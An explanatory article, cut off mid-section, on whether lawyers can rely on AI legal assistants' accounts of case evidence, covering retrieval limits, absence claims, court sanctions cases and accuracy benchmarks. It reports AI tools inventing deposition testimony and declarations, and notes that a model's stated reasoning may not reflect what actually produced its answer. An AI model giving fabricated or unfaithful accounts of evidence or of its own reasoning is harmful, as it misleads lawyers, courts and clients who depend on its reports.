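# Can attorneys trust an AI legal assistant's stated reasoning about the evidence in a case?

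## What an attorney relies on when an AI assistant describes the evidence

An AI legal assistant answers a lawyer's questions about the law or the documents in a case. It is built on a large language model, which is software that generates text a small piece at a time, following patterns from a vast amount of human writing. Lawyers use these assistants for legal research and drafting, and now also to learn what a case record proves. The record is the evidence in a case, including testimony, documents and sworn declarations. On a motion or an appeal, "record" means only the evidence properly before the court.

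An AI assistant's answer about a record usually comes with citations and some explanation of why the answer follows. That explanation is the assistant's stated reasoning. It may appear in the answer itself or in a visible chain of thought, the working text that some models write before they answer.

Some answers are absence claims, which say that the record contains no evidence of something. They matter a good deal at summary judgment, a ruling a court makes without trial when the evidence leaves no genuine dispute over a material fact. A defendant seeking summary judgment often argues that the record contains no evidence on a point the plaintiff has to prove.

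### An invented example

In a hypothetical case, a warehouse worker sues her former employer for failing to accommodate a disability. The assistant reports that the 4,000-page record "contains no evidence that the plaintiff made a specific request for accommodation". The record includes a text message to a supervisor that reads: "My doctor says I can't lift over 20 pounds until March. Is there anything at the front desk?" Whether this message counts as a request depends on a legal test.

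### From case file to answer

Someone must first load the documents, and products differ in how many they accept. LawNext's *LexisNexis Expands Lexis+ with Protégé* (2026) reports a limit of 100,000 documents for Protégé Vault, the document workspace in LexisNexis's assistant. Harvey's *Getting Started with Assistant* lists a limit of 50 uploaded documents per query. Relativity's Assist, a question-answering tool for litigation documents, uses indexes of up to 300,000 documents each, according to the company's *Assist (aiR Assist)*.

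A document can be in the case file but outside the collection that the assistant searches. Deep Dive, the question-answering tool from the litigation software company Everlaw, does not search deposition transcripts that lawyers have uploaded to Storybuilder, the part of the platform where they assemble their case. A separate tool searches those transcripts. In Relativity's Assist, the user chooses one index to search, and the answer draws only on documents that the user has permission to open, so two colleagues with different permissions can get different answers to the same question.

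Next, the software needs text. Assist cannot index a scanned letter or a screenshot until optical character recognition (OCR) turns the picture into characters. According to Relativity's *Frequently asked questions*, Assist also skips any document with more than 5 megabytes of extracted text and does not list it among the indexing errors. At roughly 2,000 characters per page, that limit is about 2,500 pages. Few single documents are that long, but a whole record saved as one combined file could exceed the limit, and a lawyer who checked the error list would not see that Assist had skipped it.

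Extraction can also garble the text it captures. *Tasks and Roles in Legal AI* (Koenecke, Stiglitz and colleagues, 2025) describes line numbers that end up mixed into the text of legal documents, and trial transcripts in which software splits one speaker's words and attributes part of them to someone else. Harvey warns that its assistant processes text from left to right across the page, which makes multi-column layouts hard to handle. Condensed deposition transcripts, which print several pages side by side on a sheet, have this kind of layout. According to OpenAI's *Uploading files and audio to ChatGPT*, ChatGPT can analyze the images in a PDF attached directly to a chat, but may leave out images embedded in files saved to a project.

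A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. Engineers call this limit the context window and measure it in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. If the case file fits, the software can give the model all of it. If it doesn't fit, the software has to select passages for the model to read, a step called retrieval. The whole arrangement is usually called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG.

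According to Relativity, the language model in Assist reads the question, decides whether the tool should answer it, and writes search queries. The software runs those queries against an index of "chunks", short stretches of text cut from the documents. It then passes the selected passages and the question back to the model, which composes an answer from them. Everlaw says its comparable tool, Deep Dive, retrieves up to 200 possibly relevant documents and analyzes up to 50 of them. The answer uses none of the remaining documents, which may number in the millions.

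General-purpose chatbots can mix the two methods. According to OpenAI's *Optimizing File Uploads in ChatGPT Enterprise*, ChatGPT Enterprise gives the model up to 110,000 tokens of uploaded text directly, and the model can reach the rest only by search. If a single file exceeds the limit, the model gets its first 110,000 tokens. If several files together exceed it, the system divides 55,000 tokens evenly among them and another 55,000 in proportion to what is left of each. OpenAI equates 128,000 tokens with roughly 200 pages of text, or nearer 350 pages for PDFs that mix text and images. By the text-only estimate, 110,000 tokens come to about 170 pages, or some 4 percent of a 4,000-page record. OpenAI warns that these details can change without notice, and they may have changed already.

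Projects in Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, load all their files until they approach the context limit, then switch to retrieving passages and display a visual indicator. Anthropic's *Retrieval augmented generation (RAG) for projects* (2026) states that answers stay as good after the switch but gives no measurements.

CoCounsel, the assistant from Thomson Reuters, keeps the two methods apart under different names. Thomson Reuters' *How CoCounsel works* distinguishes "research" skills, which answer one question across a large dataset, from "review" skills, which read files word for word and fill in a table with a response for every question and every file. The document-review skill takes 200 files at a time, according to Thomson Reuters' *Skill* page for it. The choice matters a great deal for an absence claim. Both routes can end in the same sentence, "there is no evidence of X", but a search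 has examined a selection while a review has gone through each file. (A model that has every page in front of it can still overlook one.)

In the last step, the model writes its answer. Bryant's *Built to Be Questioned*, an account of how Relativity tests Assist, points out that a person who does not know something tends to hesitate, while a language model is likely to fill the gap as confidently as it writes everything else. When it fills the gap with an invented case, quotation or piece of testimony presented as fact, this is usually called a hallucination. Relativity also acknowledges that identical prompts can produce slightly different responses in Assist. And a model that writes from documents takes their contents as given. Everlaw states that Deep Dive weighs whether a document is relevant to the question but does not determine whether its contents are true.

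### What appears on the screen

Linked citations are now standard. Harvey provides them for every answer drawn from uploaded documents, and Clio includes them in the text of its deposition analyses. LawNext reports that citations in Protégé Vault link to the exact passage, spreadsheet row or timestamp. Clicking a citation in Assist opens the document with the cited words highlighted.

The quotations still need some care. Relativity's *Prompting* notes that when text came from OCR, the model may correct small recognition errors as it cites, so the quoted words may not match the extracted text exactly. Everlaw's *Beta* guide, for testers of a newer version of Deep Dive, says that a highlight sometimes doesn't appear because the "quote" draws on several separate parts of a document. A lawyer who pasted such a quotation into a brief would be presenting separate passages as continuous text.

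Some vendors add automatic citation checks, which test different things. LexisNexis's new Shepard's Verify flags legal citations that it cannot match to a real authority. LawNext infers from the company's description that the tool does not test whether the authority supports the proposition. CoCounsel's Verify function does more to help lawyers check that support. Colbert (2026), writing for Thomson Reuters in *If You Can’t Verify It, You Can’t Sign It*, explains that it sets every assertion in a research report beside the relevant source passages so that the lawyer can compare them. If the assertion is that something is absent from the sources, there is no passage to compare it with.

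The search record is more useful for checking a claim that the documents contain no evidence of something. According to Relativity, Assist has an expandable summary that lists the index, the searches it attempted, and how many documents it found, kept after re-ranking and filtering, and cited. The summary also shows whether Assist verified that the citations were grounded in the documents. A lawyer could see, for example, that the tool searched for "accommodation" but never for "light duty". The summary cannot list relevant documents that no search found.

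An AI legal assistant may also show its "reasoning", which can be a log of its actions, a summary written by a second model, or an explanation composed as part of the answer. Under the label "thinking", the test version of Deep Dive shows brief statements of its plan, a log of the searches it ran, and observations on the results with next steps. Everlaw suggests that lawyers use these to see how the tool interpreted a request. The log records actions rather than a chain of thought, and lawyers may see less of the chain of thought than they suppose. Anthropic's *Thinking*, a page for developers who build on its Claude models, states that no setting returns the raw chain of thought. Developers can get a summary written by a different model, which Anthropic says preserves the key ideas, but on the newest models the default setting hides even the summary. Some legal products build on these models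 (LexisNexis's platform includes Anthropic-powered skills, according to LawNext), and each vendor decides what to show the lawyer.

### Four questions inside "can I trust it?"

Whether a lawyer should trust an answer depends on at least four things, and any one of them can be wrong even when the other three are right. The cases below are also invented.

| Question | A case in which only this goes wrong |
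|---|---|
| Is the claim true? | The answer takes an inspection date from the only log in the record, cites the log and says so, but the foreman wrote down a false date. |
| Does the cited passage support the claim? | The answer gives the right dismissal date and took it, as it explains, from the dismissal letter, but the citation opens a page of the staff handbook. |
| Was the search complete? | The answer correctly states that a manager knew of an injury in June and rests, as it explains, on his email, but the search missed testimony that he had known since April. |
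| Is the stated reasoning faithful? | After a full search, the answer correctly states that a witness missed a meeting and cites the sign-in sheet. It credits the sheet, when the wording of the lawyer's question had in fact produced the answer. |

Support is the easiest of these to check by hand. A passage supports a claim if it bears the claim out when read in context, and a lawyer can judge that with the document open. Truth is harder to check, because documents can contain errors and witnesses can lie. In a contested case, whether the claim is true may be what the trial has to decide.

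Faithfulness is the degree to which stated reasoning reflects what actually produced the answer. It is separate from correctness, so a faithful reason can still be wrong. Vendors sometimes use the word differently. Bryant, for example, applies it to whether an answer preserves what the documents say, including their strength and qualifications, which is closer to support. A lawyer cannot determine faithfulness in the research sense by opening the cited page, and researchers have had to devise experiments to measure it.

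Completeness involves two kinds of error. An error of commission, such as an invented quotation, is visible in the output, and someone who checks every citation has a fair chance of catching it. An error of omission leaves out something relevant, and nothing in the output points to it. A false claim that something is absent from the evidence combines the two, because the attorney can read the claim but the output omits the evidence that would disprove it.

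The standard measure of completeness is recall, the share of the relevant items in a collection that a search finds. If twenty documents bear on a question and the search finds fifteen, recall is 75 percent. That might be enough to get the gist of a dispute, but it may be useless for an absence claim, because one missed document can make the claim false. Calculating recall also requires knowing how many relevant items there are, which a lawyer in a live case seldom knows.

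Bryant argues that recall is the wrong measure for a tool like Assist, because its answers are prose with no single correct text to score them against, and nobody has labelled every document in a large litigation collection. Relativity instead runs more than a dozen checks on the answers, including whether the retrieved material supports each claim and whether each citation supports its sentence. Bryant describes the checks in some detail but gives no pass rates. They look well chosen for catching false or unsupported statements. But she also writes that the failures that matter for Assist "aren't retrieval failures". That is hard to accept when Assist claims that something is absent from the documents, because a check against retrieved material cannot detect a document that retrieval missed.

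A Relativity help page warns that Assist does not run exhaustive searches or review each document individually, and that its results are less accurate when the answer depends on scattered or unclear information. Yet the same page lists "Did John Maxwell send an email about the compliance policy?" among the questions to try. An attorney can easily confirm a "yes" by opening the linked email, but Assist may answer "no" because its search missed the email.

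Everlaw's *Deep Dive Ask Guide* likewise tells users that results are "not intended to be comprehensive" and discourages questions that call for a judgment, such as whether a text is true. According to Everlaw, when Deep Dive finds no answer, it tells the user that it could not find one in the documents. That message describes the result of a search. A lawyer who restates it as "the record contains no evidence" has added a claim about all 4,000 pages that the software did not make.

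## Court cases in which AI misdescribed the evidence, and the duties courts applied

Most court decisions about AI errors concern invented law, such as a brief that cites a nonexistent case or quotes words no judge wrote. Fewer concern misdescribed evidence. The clearest example is *Pauliah v. University of Mississippi Medical Center*, in which Judge Carlton Reeves of the federal district court for southern Mississippi issued a sanctions ruling on December 30, 2025.

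### Invented testimony at summary judgment

Mohan Pauliah, a former assistant professor at the University of Mississippi Medical Center, sued after losing his job. According to Midpage's *Mohan Pauliah v. University of Mississippi Medical Center, et al* (2025), his claims included breach of contract and employment discrimination. To oppose summary judgment, he filed a declaration of more than 40 single-spaced pages. It appeared to quote the defendant's employees word for word from their depositions (pretrial questioning under oath), with page and line numbers.

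Exterro's *Hallucinating the Facts* recounts that defense counsel searched the transcripts for the quoted passages and found that the statements did not exist. Reeves concluded that the declaration also "grossly mischaracterized" testimony and other facts in the record. Pauliah's attorney had used some of the invented facts to argue that the case contained genuine disputes, so the court might have sent claims to trial based on testimony that nobody gave.

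Reeves held a hearing under Rule 56(h) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which covers declarations submitted in bad faith at summary judgment. The rule lets a judge make the offending side pay the expenses it caused and impose other sanctions. According to the ruling, quoted at length in eDiscovery Today's *Multiple Fabricated Quotations from the Depositions in the Case*, Pauliah and his former attorney, a Mr. Begley, largely blamed each other. Begley said that each of them had drafted about half of the declaration. Pauliah claimed to have written two or three paragraphs, which Reeves called "preposterous". Under questioning, Pauliah admitted that he had used generative AI to draft at least part of the declaration and had not reviewed it before signing. eDiscovery Today and Exterro report that he used the AI to summarize the depositions, but neither names the tool.

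Begley had taken the depositions himself and had copies of the transcripts, so he had less excuse than most lawyers would for missing the invented testimony. Reeves found his failure to notice it "hard to fathom". The judge ordered Begley to pay $4,000 to opposing counsel and to take a course of at least three hours on AI-generated citations. Pauliah had to pay $1,000.

The case shows that precise citations can give a lawyer false comfort. The page and line numbers did not lead to the quoted testimony, and having been in the room when the witnesses testified didn't help either. But the errors were easy to prove, because the defense could look up each invented quotation. If the AI summary had instead left out a damaging passage of real testimony, the defense would have had no page number to check and would have had to know the transcripts well enough to notice the omission.

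### Declarations that were not in the record

A judge in the same district had already signed an order with a similar error. On July 20, 2025, Judge Henry Wingate issued a temporary restraining order in a challenge to a Mississippi statute. The defendants soon asked him to clarify it, in a motion that the law firm Ropes & Gray quotes in its tracker of court decisions on AI. They pointed out that the order named the wrong parties, recited allegations that were not in the complaint, and quoted terms that were not in the statute. It also relied on declarations from four people, none of which were in the record. Grassley (2025), who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote in a letter to the judge that the four people did not appear anywhere in the case.

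Wingate replaced the order on July 23 and described its mistakes as "clerical errors". He refused the defendants' request to restore the original to the docket and explain what had gone wrong. In October, after Grassley's inquiry, Wingate (2025) wrote that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search and answer tool, "strictly as a foundational drafting assistant" to synthesize public information on the docket, and that an early draft was docketed without the usual checks. He wrote that by "clerical" he had meant a failure to confirm certain information, not an error in the core legal reasoning.

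The letter confirms that AI helped produce the order but does not trace the four declarations to Perplexity. Wingate blamed the errors on a lapse in human oversight. His distinction between information and reasoning is hard to accept, because a court that relies on testimony to decide whether to restrain someone makes that testimony part of its reasoning.

His new safeguards are also better at catching invented law than invented evidence. A second law clerk now reviews every draft independently, and staff print each cited case from Westlaw, a legal research service, and attach it to the final draft. Printing the cases would expose an invented one, but the second clerk would find an invented declaration only by comparing the draft with the docket.

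Around the same time, New Jersey federal judge Julien Neals withdrew an opinion containing made-up quotations. According to ABA Journal's *2 federal judges reveal AI use by staff members*, the opinion attributed some of them to the defendants, so it misreported what a party had said as well as the law. Neals wrote that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for legal research without permission. In 2026, New Mexico's highest court fined a lawyer over a murder conviction appeal that included police testimony invented by ChatGPT, as reported in The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*. Appeals courts generally work from the written record and don't hear the witnesses again, so they depend heavily on lawyers to describe testimony accurately.

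Reeves wrote in *Pauliah* that earlier AI cases had "largely, if not entirely" concerned legal authority, but there were some exceptions. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of court decisions about AI errors. One of its categories is misrepresented "exhibits or submissions", which he applies to *Scott v. Federal National Mortgage Association*, a June 2023 Maine case in which a plaintiff without a lawyer had also cited two invented cases. The category covers both evidence and the parties' own filings, so the number of entries in it is not the number of cases about misdescribed evidence.

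### What the count of cases can show

On October 12, 2026, Charlotin's database listed 2,184 cases, including 1,492 from the United States. The page gave October 10 as its last update. These figures come from Vaquill AI (2026), a company that sells legal data and also analyzed the database's downloadable file.

Other published totals differ mostly because the database grows so fast. Bloomberg Law's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reports 712 decisions at the end of 2025, and The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reports 1,600 in June 2026. Williams's *From Process to Evidence* (2026) gives a figure of over 2,293 but not the date he read it.

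The total is a count of decisions in which the court discussed the use of AI more than in passing and found, or implied, that a party had relied on hallucinated content. Charlotin also includes some cases in which nobody confirmed the alleged AI use. Many entries record only a warning. By Vaquill AI's count, 587 of the US entries involve lawyers, and 116 of those note a professional sanction.

No one can turn the total into an error rate either, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers have prepared with AI. That number has clearly risen. Williams cites a study of 1,600 federal civil complaints in which detection software flagged about 1 percent as containing AI-generated text in 2023 and about 18 percent in 2026. Over the same period, the database's US entries involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. Some of that growth must reflect wider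 use, and some probably reflects judges and opponents learning to check for AI errors. Dividing the entries by the estimated use would not give a reliable error rate, because complaints are only one kind of filing, detection software makes mistakes, and the database depends on what judges chose to write about.

The same gap undermines comparisons between products. Vaquill AI found that of the 587 US entries involving lawyers, 466 describe the tool as "implied" or "unidentified" and only 117 name one. Of those 117, about 57 mention ChatGPT or another GPT model, and roughly 30 to 40 mention a product sold to lawyers. The Straits Times reports that the data suggest specialized legal tools are more reliable than general chatbots, but ChatGPT may appear more often because more people use it. In *Farris*, a 2026 decision of the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit, a lawyer admitted using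 CoCounsel, and the court warned that the risk remains even with tools from trusted legal technology companies.

The database also contains only errors that somebody caught and a court then wrote about. The Volokh Conspiracy's *AI Hallucination Stemming from Contract Lawyer's Research* (2025) calls the reported decisions "likely just the tip of the iceberg", since judges will not mention many of the errors and most decisions come from state trial courts whose rulings don't appear on Westlaw. Even a prominent case can take time to be added, and the database did not yet include *Pauliah* when eDiscovery Today wrote about it.

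Errors of omission are the least likely to be recorded in the database. The company LawDistrict sorted 3,609 errors from the database by type, and Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) reports that 53 percent were invented citations, 26 percent misrepresented real cases, and 20 percent were false quotations. These three types make up 99 percent of the errors, and a reader could see all of them on the page, so the figures don't show that AI tools rarely leave anything out.

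The invented warehouse case shows why. Suppose the employer's lawyer asks an assistant whether the worker ever requested accommodation, gets the answer "no evidence", and says so in a motion. The worker's lawyer produces the text message about light work, and the judge denies the motion. Everyone in court sees an ordinary oversight, and probably nobody asks about AI. Now suppose the worker's own lawyer asked the same question, got the same answer and advised her to drop the claim. This mistake would do more harm to the client, but no court would hear of it, so it would not appear in any database of court decisions.

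### What a lawyer certifies by signing

The duty to check facts is older than AI. Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure applies to papers that lawyers, and people without lawyers, present to a federal court in a civil case. Whoever presents the paper certifies its contents to the best of their knowledge, information and belief, "formed after an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances". Two parts of the rule concern the evidence:

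- Under Rule 11(b)(3), factual contentions must have evidentiary support. If they don't have it yet, the lawyer must specifically identify them as likely to have support after further investigation or discovery, the stage at which the parties obtain evidence from each other.
- Under Rule 11(b)(4), denials of factual contentions must be warranted on the evidence. Otherwise the lawyer must identify them as reasonably based on belief or a lack of information.

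In the warehouse case, the worker's lawyer would need support for the statement that she asked for lighter duties, and the employer's lawyer would need a basis for denying it. If that basis is an assistant's report that the record contains no request, whether asking the assistant was a reasonable inquiry would depend on circumstances such as the size of the record, the time the lawyer had, and whether the lawyer knew that the software had read only some of the documents. *Pauliah* doesn't settle this, because the false statements there were quotations that anyone with the transcripts could look up.

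A lawyer can be wrong without violating Rule 11. The rule requires a reasonable inquiry, and some courts require more than carelessness before they impose sanctions on their own initiative. In *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*, a 2026 trademark case in New York, Judge Failla held that she had to find subjective bad faith. According to The National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026), she found it in a lawyer who ran his brief through three rounds of AI review but never checked the citations himself, and she entered a default judgment against his client. A court would be much less likely to find bad faith in an honest lawyer who searched the evidence seriously before repeating a mistaken claim that something was absent from it.

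### Rules written for AI

The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, from 2024, applies existing ethics rules to generative AI. ABA opinions are advisory, but courts and state bars often draw on them. As Williams explains, the opinion calls on lawyers to have a reasonable understanding of a tool's "capabilities and limitations" and to check its output as much as the tool and the task require. A lawyer who uses an assistant to suggest deposition questions could therefore check less than one who uses it to establish that a document does not exist. The opinion also allows less checking when earlier testing has given the lawyer a reasonable basis for relying on the tool's results.

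New York's court system adopted Part 161 of its rules in March 2026, effective June 1. It permits the use of AI and contains a model rule that individual judges may adopt. Where a judge has adopted it, people who use AI must understand the tool's capabilities and limitations, "carefully review" the filing, and "independently ensure" that it contains no "fabricated or fictitious cases, statutes, or other material". Signing the filing certifies the review. The words "other material" seem broad enough to cover an invented deposition quotation. They are a poor fit for a text message the AI missed, because a filing that overlooks evidence may contain nothing fictitious. The duty of careful review is wider, but a lawyer could review every sentence of such a filing and still not find the message.

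Some other rules are narrower still. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) quotes a state court rule change that requires filings to verify that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited". That wording addresses the law in a filing, so for the evidence a lawyer would have to look to the general duties.

The other side's lawyers provide another check, though courts have been cautious about making it a duty. In *Dec v. Mullin*, decided on March 30, 2026, the federal appeals court for the Seventh Circuit considered a brief that cited two nonexistent cases and contained a false quotation. The lawyer denied using AI and later admitted copying the cases from another brief, which nobody could locate. The court admonished him but went no further, according to Mondaq, a site that publishes law firms' articles. He had not intended to mislead anyone, he was contrite,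 and the invented cases supported a legal standard that nobody disputed.

The judges added that opposing counsel's failure to catch the errors "gives us pause, albeit to a lesser degree". They criticized the failure but did not create a formal duty to audit an opponent's work.

Opponents may be better placed to catch errors about evidence than errors about law. They usually have the same transcripts and exhibits, and their client may remember what happened. The defense in *Pauliah* only had to check the depositions. A worker who sent a text message can tell her lawyer that it exists. This protection is weaker when the opponent has no lawyer. It disappears when the assistant's mistake harms the side that asked the question, because the opponent has no reason to point out evidence that would hurt its own case.

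### Can a lawyer know how much checking is enough?

Williams, who works at a New York appeals court and the University at Buffalo, argues that these rules require review but don't provide the evidence needed to do it well. He compared the duties in the rules, policies, bar reports and training materials that guide New York's courts and lawyers with research on how people use automated tools. He argues that together these duties require appropriate reliance, which means accepting a tool's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. To decide how much checking a task needs, a lawyer needs to know how often the tool fails at that task, how serious the failures are, and how likely a reviewer is to notice them.

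The New York documents repeatedly call for this information. Training materials tell lawyers to find out whether a tool has "a known error rate". A state bar report advises legal aid organizations to measure their own error rates, although they have less money and technical expertise than most. The state bar has acknowledged that independent studies and benchmarks are not available. Williams concludes that the legal system has used procedures, namely training, checklists and human review, in place of evidence.

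One of Williams's examples is *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a 2026 case in northern Mississippi. A law firm there had a written policy requiring independent verification of an AI tool's output, but one of its lawyers filed invented citations anyway. Williams blames the policy for not specifying how much verification the tool and task required. The example does not support him very well, because the lawyer failed to follow a simple instruction. Lawyers don't need an error rate to know that they should look up a case before citing it, or that they should check quotations like those in *Pauliah*.

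Williams's argument is much stronger for omissions. When an assistant reports "no evidence", a lawyer deciding whether to spend another 30 hours reading the record needs to know how often such reports are wrong. Williams writes that for errors of this kind, reviewing the output "cannot discharge the duty, even in principle", because the only way to find what is missing is to redo the work.

Partners have never had published error rates for junior associates either, but a partner gets to know an associate's habits over months and can ask which boxes of documents the associate opened. A software company can change the model behind a product between one case and the next, and Williams cites research showing that performance can shift even within a single named version.

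Opinion 512's provision on prior testing is the best answer to Williams's claim that the rules provide no way to obtain evidence. In the opinion's example, a lawyer uses AI to summarize many long contracts. If the lawyer has already compared the tool's summaries with a smaller set of contracts and found them accurate, the lawyer may not need to read the whole collection. Williams replies that such trials are private, unrecorded and run on whatever documents are at hand. He also argues that statistical methods do not apply to generated documents, because each one is a particular piece of writing.

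That last point goes too far for claims that something is absent from a file. It may be true of a brief, which can be good or bad in many ways, but a lawyer can usually determine whether a file contains a request for accommodation by reading it, though lawyers may still disagree about what counts as a request. This resembles technology-assisted review, in which software sorts documents by relevance and lawyers estimate its recall from samples that people have labelled. Williams himself treats that field as the one part of legal technology with a sound body of evidence.

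A lawyer can usefully test an assistant on a file she has read in full, but a small test proves less than it seems to. If she asks 20 questions about whether the file contains particular evidence, a tool that is wrong 14 percent of the time will still answer them all correctly in about one test in 20. To rule out an error rate above 1 percent with 95 percent confidence, she would need about 300 correct answers and no mistakes. If none of the evidence she asks about is in the file, a tool that always answers "no" will pass, so the test also has to include evidence that is in the file but hard to find.

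Opinion 512 leaves the lawyer to decide how large the test should be and what error rate is acceptable. She also has to judge whether the result applies to the next case. Williams warns that results from a test on clean text do not carry over to a 500-page scanned record. The design of some products makes the problem worse. If a lawyer tested a Claude project on 100 pages and then used it on 4,000, the project would have switched to retrieval, so she would not have tested the method that produced her answer.

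## Tests of how accurate AI legal analysis is

A lawyer without time to ask an assistant 300 test questions may look for published tests instead. In two recent studies, AI did better than federal judges and law professors, though it did not have to find facts in a large record in either study.

### AI against judges and professors

In *Silicon Formalism*, Eric Posner and Shivam Saran of the University of Chicago gave OpenAI's GPT-5 a case that federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. GPT-5 reportedly reached the legally correct result every time, while the judges did so 52 percent of the time.

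*Law Matters—Less Than We Thought* (Klerman and Spamann, 2024) reports the original experiment, in which 61 federal judges decided which state's law applied to a realistic but fictitious car accident. Klerman and Spamann varied whether the court sat in Wyoming or South Dakota, whether the accident happened in Kansas or Nebraska, and which side was more sympathetic. On the blog Conflict of Laws, they explain that critics of modern American law in this area think open-ended standards, such as the "most significant relationship" test, leave judges room for bias. An older rule applies the law of the place where the wrong occurred. The experiment produced only weak evidence that the law influenced the judges' decisions.

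The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* describes Posner's April 2026 lecture on these studies. According to this account, the AI models applied the rules consistently and without mistakes, while the judges sometimes got the facts or the law wrong. Part of the gap depends on what counts as an error. *Silicon Formalism* treats every departure from the law as an error, although its authors acknowledge that a judge applying a loose standard may be using discretion the standard allows.

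The experimenters also wrote the facts, so GPT-5 did not have to work them out from conflicting evidence. In a real case file, a person's driver's license might show a home address in Kansas while their lease shows one in Nebraska. A lawyer would have to find both documents before applying a choice-of-law rule.

Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that 31 federal judges had already decided. Precedent strongly affected the model's decisions. Sympathy for the defendant did not affect them, though it had swayed the judges a little. In a lecture, Posner called the AI a "formalist" and said that law students tend to apply the law in the same rigid way. He also warned that the reasons an AI gives may not be what produced its decision.

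The second study, *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers* (Salinas, Frieders and colleagues, 2026), used questions with less clear-cut answers. Sixteen contracts professors wrote questions of the kind that students bring to office hours, and the researchers chose 40 of them. The professors and two Google systems, Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM, wrote short answers. The professors then compared pairs of answers without knowing the source and picked the one they would rather give a student. Across 2,918 comparisons, they preferred the AI answer to a colleague's about 75 percent of the time. They flagged 3.5 percent of the AI answers as likely to mislead students or hinder learning, compared with 12 percent of their colleagues' answers.

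This is good evidence that AI can explain contract law well enough to satisfy professors who teach it. But the professors did not grade the answers for correctness. They also tended to prefer longer answers, although length and other stylistic features explained only part of the AI's advantage.

Another result from the same study is more relevant to legal assistants that search documents. NotebookLM could retrieve passages from the professors' casebook, while Gemini relied on its training. Even on questions that the casebook answered, NotebookLM won only 42 percent of its comparisons with Gemini. Perhaps Gemini's training covered basic contract law well enough to make the casebook unnecessary. But no model's training covers what a warehouse worker texted her supervisor, so a good score on contract law is little indication of how well a tool would find that message.

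### Research tools and document benchmarks

Commercial legal research tools did worse in an earlier test. In a Stanford study that Williams cites, *Assessing the Reliability of Leading AI Legal Research Tools* (2025), they gave incorrect or unsupported answers to 17 to 33 percent of questions, depending on the product. Vendors have changed their products since then, so these are not current error rates. The questions were also about law, and a tool could improve at those without getting better at finding a fact in a case file.

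Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring method. Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophants in the Courtroom*, point out that most legal benchmarks supply a passage, such as a contract clause or case description, for the model to classify or reason about. The model therefore doesn't have to search for the relevant text.

LegalBench-RAG is closer to document work. It marks where the passages needed for each answer appear in the source documents, which makes it a useful test of whether a search finds them. But if every question has a passage that answers it, the benchmark can't show how a tool behaves when the documents contain no answer.

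Writing a full legal analysis seems to be harder for models than answering questions about a passage. In CourtReasoner, a 2025 benchmark, models write legal analyses like those in judicial opinions. Molfetta and colleagues report that most of these analyses contained invalid reasoning or irrelevant citations.

A better test for litigators, which none of these benchmarks provides, would use a complete case file, including poor scans and near-duplicate emails. A commercial assistant would answer questions that lawyers had already answered by reading the whole file. The results would include separate error rates for "yes" and "no evidence" answers.

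### GPT-5.4 on human rights cases

A model can reason badly even when it is given all the relevant text. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on recent freedom of expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights and scored its reasoning separately from its conclusions. For each case, the model received the facts as the Court had set them out and the relevant national law, which together averaged about 5,000 words. The model then wrote an assessment and predicted whether the Court had found a violation.

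In these cases, the Court asks whether the state interfered with someone's expression, whether the interference was lawful, whether it had a legitimate aim, and whether it was necessary in a democratic society. The researchers tried three prompts. One gave only basic instructions, and another included a legal expert's description of these four steps. The third told the model to first work out the steps from the Court's official guide.

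Three senior law students, supervised by an expert, compared the model's assessments with the Court's own in 22 cases. They recorded whether each step was present and rated how thoroughly the model had carried it out, on a scale from 1 to 5. Nearly all the steps were present, and the average rating was 3.95 with the basic prompt and 4.45 with the expert's prompt.

To check how GPT-5.4 used the facts, the researchers had software compare the numbered paragraphs it cited from the text it had received with those the Court had cited. The model never cited a paragraph that didn't exist. It cited 81 to 86 percent of the paragraphs that the Court relied on, counting only those in the facts it had received. But it cited about 21 paragraphs per case, compared with the Court's 13. These results are encouraging for citations, but this check would not detect whether a model had misread a real paragraph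 that it cited.

The model's predictions were much less impressive. They were correct in 82 percent of the cases with the basic prompt and 77 percent with each of the other two, which produced better-reasoned assessments. Predicting a violation every time would also have been correct in 77 percent of the cases. The students' ratings of the reasoning were almost the same for correct and incorrect predictions, at 4.27 and 4.20. The sample was small and most of the ratings were high, so the study could have missed a modest link between good reasoning and correct predictions. Still, it gives lawyers little basis for treating a correct result as a sign of sound reasoning.

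One of the cases, *Tergek v Türkiye*, concerned printouts and photocopies sent to a prisoner. GPT-5.4 gave weight to a lower Turkish court's finding that the restriction was unlawful, although Turkey's Constitutional Court had overturned that finding. The European Court accepted that the restriction was lawful because the parties did not dispute it, but the model had not received the submissions that showed this. The Court also accepted that prison staff could not reasonably check large numbers of photocopies, a practical point that the model missed.

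The first two problems could easily occur in an ordinary case file. A withdrawn report may still look authoritative, and a concession may appear only in a filing that nobody uploaded.

Raina and colleagues also had three AI models grade the assessments. The models' ratings agreed with each other more than the students' did, but were only weakly related to the students' average. A strong relationship was unlikely because the students' scores were bunched near the top of the scale, but the result is still a reason for caution about benchmarks that rely on AI graders.

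### When the client's story is wrong

The benchmark *DLawBench* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model can question a client well enough to get past a one-sided account. It is built from 461 published court cases, 264 under Chinese law and 197 under US law. Legal experts wrote two versions of each important fact, one giving the client's belief in everyday language and the other based on the court's findings. In an average case, the two sides disputed roughly 69 percent of the facts.

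The model plays the lawyer. It has up to ten turns to interview a simulated client who knows only the client's version, and then it writes a legal memo. AI graders compare the interview and the memo with both versions.

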